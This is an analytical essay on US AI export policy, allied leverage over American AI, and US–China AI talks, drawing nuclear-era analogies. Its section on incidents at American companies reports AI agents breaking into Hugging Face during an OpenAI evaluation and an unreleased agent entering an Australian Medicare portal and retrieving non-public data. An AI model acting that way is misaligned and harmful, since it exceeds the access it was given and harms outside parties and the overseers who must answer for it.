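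In May 2025, the week his administration rescinded the diffusion rule, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced the large campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the Emirati government promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent diversion of American technology, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed company, Humain, arranged to buy Nvidia chips during the trip.

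The licences came some time after the deals were announced. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. These requirements answered some of the objections in the Carnegie article, which describes critics' fears that a host government could steal model weights or seize a data centre. Saudi agents had infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015. The critics who feared theft wanted the most capable systems kept out of the Gulf altogether, so for them reporting requirements were a weak substitute.

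### Buying American

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government helps finance the packages it selects. The stated aim is to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries. Sellers have to obey American export controls, but the order sets no conditions on AI that buyers develop themselves.

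Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, offers partnership on similar terms to countries that matter to the AI supply chain. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven initial signatories. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they promise to coordinate on investment security, protect sensitive technologies and reduce excessive dependencies. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration's closest reference to safe development is a sentence recognising that trustworthy systems are essential to security and prosperity.

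Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the group, has been open about its commercial purpose, saying at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default". By late June 2026 the group had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Signatories commit to pro-growth AI policies, trusted technology and investment in infrastructure. NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* quotes Helberg explaining at the signing: "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction."

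He was speaking on 25 June, when his own government had been restricting foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost two weeks. A letter had told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to the models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied partly on its power to stop technology from reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. It had never before treated access to a model as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the letter.

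A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners of Anthropic from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The published accounts describe no step that an allied government could have taken to regain access for its citizens. Besides its promises on security risks and future standards, Anthropic agreed to tell the government of any malicious activity, The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. These are safety conditions of a kind, but Washington used access to foreign markets to obtain them from an American company, not from an allied government.

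### The November 2026 rule

On 15 November 2026 ten Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They promised to protect the sensitive technologies that AI supply chains depend on, as well as infrastructure such as ports, power and communications networks. They also resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed include one on "SI security and resilience". SI stands for super intelligence, the American government's preferred term, though according to a footnote some participants take it to mean artificial intelligence.

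On the same day, the Commerce Department announced a new rule requiring licences for chip exports to Singapore, one of the signatories, and to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The department cited a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these five countries would end up in China. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can.

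The rule mainly targets remote access, because Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting time on chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies.

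The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an installed chip can come under the rule if its owner starts using it for a restricted customer. This restores a little of the leverage that a leader loses on delivery, because an owner who breaks American law can lose future supplies. A similar rule could in principle require a licence for a training run that lacked adequate safeguards, but Washington would then need to know what the chip was computing, which is harder to find out than who is renting it.

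The rule's legal basis may be weak. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act to cover it. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

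### Whether any condition concerned an ally's own training

The table sorts these measures by what the United States asked for.

| Measure | Keep technology from China | Guard chips or weights | Buy American | Develop AI safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese machine controls, 2023–24 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A general promise, with the full text unpublished |
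| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Gulf agreements, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and invest in the United States | No |
| AI Exports Program, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pax Silica, 2025–26 | In effect | Yes | Encouraged | No |
| Letters to Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Asked of the company, not of allies |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Yes | Through customer checks | American companies exempt | No |

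Apart from G42's promise, no measure called for an ally to train its own models more carefully. The San Francisco Declaration covers technologies whose "misuse" could threaten the participants, and that word might include carelessness by a laboratory in a member state. But the rest of the passage is about theft, illicit transfer and hostile buyers, so the signatories probably did not have this in mind.

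Governments other than the United States have demanded safe development. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also wanted independent evaluators to have adequate access to the models, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not join. The organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown, and they did not tie any of their requests to the supply of chips. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November, likewise refers to a shared responsibility to protect citizens and encourage innovation.

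Washington may have been silent about allies' own models because they still lag behind American ones, giving officials little reason to fear them, whereas Chinese access to American chips has worried officials since 2022. The administration has also preferred voluntary cooperation at home, which it set out in an executive order of 2 June 2026, and it would have been odd to require more of allies than of American companies. Washington's position may change if an allied laboratory reaches the frontier or causes a serious accident.

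### Belfield's certified buyers

Several writers want to make safety a condition of supply, as Belfield does with the certification in his Secure Chips Agreement. Judging from the domestic rules that he describes, inspectors would check whether an importing state's government makes developers:

- give notice of a large training run and assess its risks beforehand;
- protect their weights against criminals and, eventually, foreign states;
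- let auditors see how the largest data centres use their chips;
- pass independent tests before releasing a model.

A company that refused could not assemble enough chips for a frontier run. Once the chip registry he proposes existed, Belfield would track each chip from owner to owner and send auditors to check a random sample. He expects the whole system to take years or decades.

One objection to these demands is that states will buy elsewhere. Supporters of diffusion argue that American controls on commercial satellites helped rival space industries grow. Saudi Arabia, facing limits on American chips, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. In late 2024, supporters of control could answer that China made too few advanced chips to export many. The Carnegie article acknowledges that this advantage will probably not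 last. A certification system would give the United States the most leverage now, but none has been built, and that leverage would shrink as Chinese production grew.

Belfield's scheme also depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The machine controls show that two of them will restrict sales to an adversary under pressure from Washington. It would be much harder to persuade them to refuse a friendly country because an inspector objected to its AI law, since they would lack even the common enemy that COCOM's members shared.

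### O'Keefe's bargain

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace" in 2024. He took the name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology with states that accepted controls on it. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Because members would control most of the chip supply chain, they could enforce the agreement by denying hardware to states that did not regulate.

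O'Keefe would increase *G*, the offer for stopping in the stopping rule. An ally that accepted the rules would gain access to the technology and a share of the technology's earnings. This is more attractive than the diffusion rule, which mostly restricted what middle-tier countries could have.

Commercial interests are the main obstacle. The companies that sell chips and cloud services gain from every additional customer, including badly regulated ones, and in May 2025 they helped to bring down a rule that required much less of buyers than O'Keefe would. Success in Helberg's program is measured partly by how widely American technology spreads. Civilian nuclear help from abroad brought India closer to its 1974 test, and sharing the benefits of AI could likewise equip a government that later ignored its commitments.

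### A coalition to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if developers build it soon, proposes halting the advance of AI capabilities, probably under the leadership of the United States and China. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Hitler. It suggests that nuclear non-proliferation is an inadequate comparison, because that system lets some states keep the weapon, whereas MIRI's agreement would bind the superpowers and their companies too. The agreement would restrict research as well as training, so that a state could not prepare in secret until it needed only one final training run.

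To enforce a halt, the author lists export controls on chips and chip-making machines, monitoring of how companies make, distribute and use computing power, inducements, and the threat of enforcement. A state that refused to halt would lose its supplies. The author thinks some governments and companies want superintelligence too much for threats to deter them, so the coalition would have to make building it impossible, which is denial more than restraint.

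China's participation would answer much of the objection to Belfield's scheme, because an ally cut off by Washington could no longer turn to Beijing. It would repeat on a larger scale the superpower cooperation that closed off nuclear suppliers in the 1970s. Such a coalition would be hard to keep together. The author admits that critics could call the threat unclear, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat that unites them. The halt might need to last for decades.

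American policy on AI exports has so far been much less durable. A new administration dropped the diffusion rule after four months. If each presidential election brought a one-in-four chance (an invented figure) that new officials would abandon a safety condition, the condition would have about a 24 percent chance (0.75⁵) of surviving five elections over twenty years. An ally that made this calculation might hedge in the nuclear sense, complying in public while keeping its engineers and chips ready.

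Congress could make the condition harder to reverse by writing it into law, as it did with nuclear sanctions in the 1970s, though it later passed the waiver that let Pakistan keep its aid. Congress has written no such condition for AI. The bureau had asked for a new law even for the narrower aim of stopping Chinese companies from renting chips, and in November 2026 the administration went ahead without one.

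## When the most dangerous AI programs belong to the bloc leader

In the 1970s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and was trying to stop South Korea and Taiwan from building their first. The AI programs that cause the most alarm today belong to American companies, and no allied developer has caught up with them. A critic could accept the nuclear record on how a leader restrains its allies and still object that pressure on allies is now aimed at the wrong countries.

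The nuclear powers faced a similar complaint. In Article VI of the NPT they promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming, and other members have accused them ever since of doing too little. But an AI system can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, as happened several times in 2026, whereas a stored bomb harms nobody unless a leader orders its use or a safeguard fails.

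### Incidents at American companies

During an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks without supervision at each step. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the break-in.

After that attack, OpenAI reviewed earlier runs and found a case involving an allied government. On 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased agent researching medical spending had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released by the Australian government to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's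 security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August. They told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address for public tip-offs, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The company had just warned New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. An Anthropic witness said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

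The developers also slowed some of their own work. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a broader pause in September. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was ready to resume. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump has ruled out going much further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

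In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for binding rules under which independent assessors would test the most powerful models and governments could block or reverse a release. Internationally, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that verification has to reach the places where the risks are, which may not be where governments already trust one another. Ryan was thinking mainly of countries outside the coalition, but the breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare make his point apply inside it too, because the risk lay with the coalition's strongest member, which the other members could not inspect.

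### Whether restraining allies would still help

Supporters of restraint can answer that if a bloc leader restrained its allies, the bloc would still have fewer developers able to cause a disaster. This is a good argument if the allies' programs are dangerous in their own right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two leaders each run a program with a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that five allies each run a weaker program with a 2 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.96² × 0.98⁵, or about 17 percent a year. Stopping the five allied programs would cut it to about 8 percent, all of it from the leaders' programs. If each allied program carries a risk of only 0.5 percent, stopping all five would cut the total only from about 10 percent to about 8. Halving the risk of each leader's program instead would cut it further, to about 6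 percent.

The second set of figures is probably closer to the situation at the end of 2026, when allied models lagged well behind the American ones. That could change quickly, since abilities that appear at the frontier later spread. MIRI cites the policy researcher Helen Toner on how hard it is to keep dangerous AI from spreading while the frontier keeps advancing. On that view, a leader that restrains its allies while racing ahead itself has to restrain them anew with every new model.

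The calculation also treats the risks as separate. An ally that gave up its own program would rely more on the leader's models, so a flaw in one of them could affect hospitals, banks and ministries across the bloc. Stopping an allied program removes one source of accidents but increases the harm the remaining sources could cause.

The leader's own conduct also affects whether allies will agree to stop. South Korean officials resented a rule that let Japan own what they could not, and allies would have a stronger complaint if Washington asked them for tests that it left voluntary at home. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that fear of American AI power might push foreign governments into more reckless development to keep up. The paper is about adversaries, but the June order that cut off access to Anthropic's models gave allies a milder version of the same motive. In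 the stopping rule, the leader's program raises *V*, the value of the ally's program.

### What allies could withhold

Allies can also try to restrain the leader. The United States designs the leading AI chips but depends on other countries to make them, and its companies earn money in allied markets.

| Ally | What it could withhold | Why Washington might doubt the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | New lithography machines, and maintenance of those already installed | ASML uses American parts and sells to American customers |
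| Japan | Chip-making equipment and materials | American forces defend Japan |
| South Korea | Memory chips | American forces defend South Korea, and the chips are among its main exports |
| Taiwan | The manufacture of the chips themselves | Taiwan relies on American weapons against China |
| European Union | Access to its market for released models | The companies could delay releases or leave, and Washington could retaliate over trade |

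Taiwan shows most clearly how hard it is for allies to restrain the United States. TSMC could do more damage to American AI by refusing orders than any other company could, but Taiwan's government has the most to lose from a quarrel with Washington. The Dutch government has less to lose. ASML's machines also need regular servicing by its engineers, which gives the Dutch leverage even after delivery, as supplying reactor fuel did for the United States. But ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so the Dutch and American governments could each cut off the other's supply.

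Such a cut-off would also work slowly, because the United States could keep training dangerous models for some time with the chips it already owned.

The European Union has a more ordinary means of restraint in its AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide sales and to restrict a model or order it off the market.

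For a company with sales of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, less than the projected cost of one leading training run in 2027. An order to withdraw a model would hurt the company more. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market and largely exempts those they use only internally. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was unreleased and ran without the usual safeguards of a public product. The Commission can ask how a developer tested a model it wants to sell in Europe, but a developer can test a model for months without offering it there.

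Threats over market access also work better on companies than on governments. OpenAI sent a senior executive to Sydney to apologise and accepted the principle of mandatory reporting because it wants Australian customers and permission to operate. The American government does not need those customers, and in June it chose to give up foreign sales of two models. Australia's government is planning AI safety legislation for 2027, but its hope that American AI companies will invest in the country limits how far it will push them.

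Washington is also trying to reduce some of the leverage that allies may have over American AI. An American data centre on an ally's territory must obey the ally's law and use its electricity. On 20 November Trump announced penalties for companies that build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The penalties seem inconsistent with his program to export American AI and with the campus in Abu Dhabi. If he imposes them, allies will have fewer American data centres to regulate.

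### The stopping rule with Washington as the target

When the United States is the target, *V* is what Washington would give up by doing what its allies ask, and *L*, *d* and *c* describe the allies' threat.

Allies are unlikely to discover dangerous American AI activity. Australia, a close intelligence partner of the United States, learned that an American system had entered its government's website only when the company told it, 83 days later. Allies are also unlikely to act on what they discover, because any ally that did would lose American business and perhaps American protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that allies could impose a loss of 150 by withholding chipmaking machines and memory chips, that the chance of discovery (*d*) is 0.4, and that the chance of their acting on it (*c*) is 0.1. The expected loss to Washington is 0.4 × 0.1 × 150 = 6, so if frontier AI is worth 100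 to the United States, it will carry on. Even if discovery were certain, Washington would stop only if it thought the chance of allies acting was above two thirds.

If giving allies prompt notice of incidents and a share in the results of safety tests meant a loss of only 4 for Washington, it would do better to agree than to face an expected loss of 6. Allies are therefore more likely to obtain information and consultation than a halt. An offer (*G*) would also help. The Netherlands or South Korea could promise priority deliveries to American companies that accepted outside testing, at much less expense to themselves than a boycott.

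The Netherlands could interrupt the supply of chips alone, because the Dutch company ASML has no competitor for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If allies acted together, they would mainly spread American retaliation among themselves, which would make their threat more credible but not much larger. In September, 21 governments called for mandatory testing, which shows that some allies can agree on what to ask for. The Netherlands helped to publicise the call. South Korea and Japan would bring more leverage to such a group than most of its members, but both rely on American troops for protection against their main enemies.

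Allies may gain more by strengthening Americans who already want limits. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development. In that month's midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unrestricted data-centre building. A foreign government can give such people evidence, as Australia did by publishing its emails with OpenAI. American diplomats used Congress in a similar way against South Korea in 1975.

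### Attlee in Washington, December 1950

Britain tried to restrain the United States from using the atomic bomb during the Korean War. At a press conference on 30 November 1950, soon after Chinese armies entered the fighting in force, President Truman said that the use of atomic weapons had always been under active consideration. He also seemed to leave the decision to use them to the commander in the field. The White House explained the same day that only the president could authorise the bomb's use and that he had not done so. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, still flew to Washington for talks from 4 to 8 December.

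Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against another country, but Britain gave up this veto in 1948. By 1950 it depended on the United States economically and for defence against the Soviet Union. In return it offered troops in Korea, influence at the United Nations, and air bases from which American bombers would attack the Soviet Union in a major war.

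On 7 December Truman told Attlee privately that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should write this down. Truman refused and said that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it better. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, feared trouble in Congress over even an oral promise of consultation, and the two governments published a weaker communiqué, in which Truman said he hoped the world would never need the bomb and wanted to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might change the situation.

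Attlee won access to the president and a promise of information, but no right to veto the use of atomic weapons. There is also no good evidence that he prevented an attack. Truman had not ordered one, and his military advisers saw few suitable targets in Korea and wanted the limited stock of bombs for Europe. In April 1951 Truman transferred nine atomic bombs to the air force for possible use in the Far East.

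Britain obtained firmer terms over the American bases on its soil. In October 1951 the two governments agreed that using them in an emergency would be a joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The wording was vague, but the bases were in Britain, so it could obstruct their use. By analogy, an ally should expect more say over American AI systems that run on its territory or need its machines than over others.

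### China and its partners

China leads a looser group. It has far more computing power than any American ally. Chinese state media and commentators, cited by Asia Times (2026), credited China with AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese companies offer such partners open-weight models, cloud services and data-centre equipment.

Beijing could withhold new chips, rented computing and technical support, but it has few advanced chips to spare. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy because they wanted to develop their own. He guessed that they were "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying so, but China can hardly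 make others dependent on its chips while its own laboratories are short of them.

China has a stronger hold on raw materials. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November. China could also bring back its limits on rare earths. These controls give it leverage over the United States, whose industry needs the materials, but a poor country that only wants to run a chatbot buys few of them directly.

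Open-weight releases weaken Beijing's control more than any shortage does. Beijing cannot take back a downloaded model the way Moscow took back used reactor fuel. It can only stop releasing new ones, and French or American open models would replace much of what a partner lost.

Most of these partners are not training frontier models, so China has less to restrain abroad than the Soviet Union did in Romania. The important decision is whether a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that others could misuse, and Beijing can control that through its own law. If Beijing banned dangerous releases, Chinese companies would lose some of the foreign users they have gained. China, like the United States, must therefore decide whether to limit companies that are helping it compete.

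### The US–China dialogue

The two leaders might limit their companies more readily if each knew the other was doing so. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and Reuters reported in July that their governments planned the first AI talks of Trump's presidency. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly the same except that the Chinese one calls the dialogue the "AI Dialogue."

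The announcement of the US-China channel for AI incidents did not specify which incidents would justify using it, what each side would tell the other or when the channel would open (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. At the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control (both remarks reported in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

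Bessent described larger aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, and the next day Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, but this was a change from September, when he had resisted guardrails.

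Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, VOA reports. The Chinese account referred only to human control in general and included no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could take part by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. It also notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The new understanding covers more kinds of operation than that agreement but is less definite.

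The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is a closer Cold War counterpart than the NPT. It was meant to avoid misunderstandings after the Cuban missile crisis the year before, and it did not limit anyone's weapons. The NPT followed five years later, once the superpowers had found a common interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and most of its obligations fell on those states. An AI agreement modeled on the NPT would be easier for the two leaders to reach than limits on their own companies, but it would barely restrict the programs behind the incidents of 2026.

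Limits on the bloc leaders themselves would require each to believe the other's promise. Patell and Guest explain why that is hard, although they are writing about promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. As the technology advances, the gains from breaking a promise may come to outweigh a penalty that looked large when the governments agreed on it. The people who made the promise may also change their minds or lose office. For example, Trump, who has two years left in office, assured Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

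Patell and Guest think promises become easier to believe when a rival is unsure how much power AI will bring, because the rival then needs less reassurance. They also discuss measures that would make the feared action difficult or impossible without relying on anyone's good faith, but they call the most effective ones speculative. Advance notice of large training runs and exchanges of test results would be modest steps for the dialogue, and each government could partly check them against its own intelligence.

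The two governments kept competing around the time of the talks. Washington announced its rule on renting chips abroad four days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before a January deadline in their countries' trade truce. By early December neither government had published any text for the joint guardrails, and the announcements contained no common demand on third countries, such as a limit on who may receive advanced chips or publish the weights of a dangerous model.
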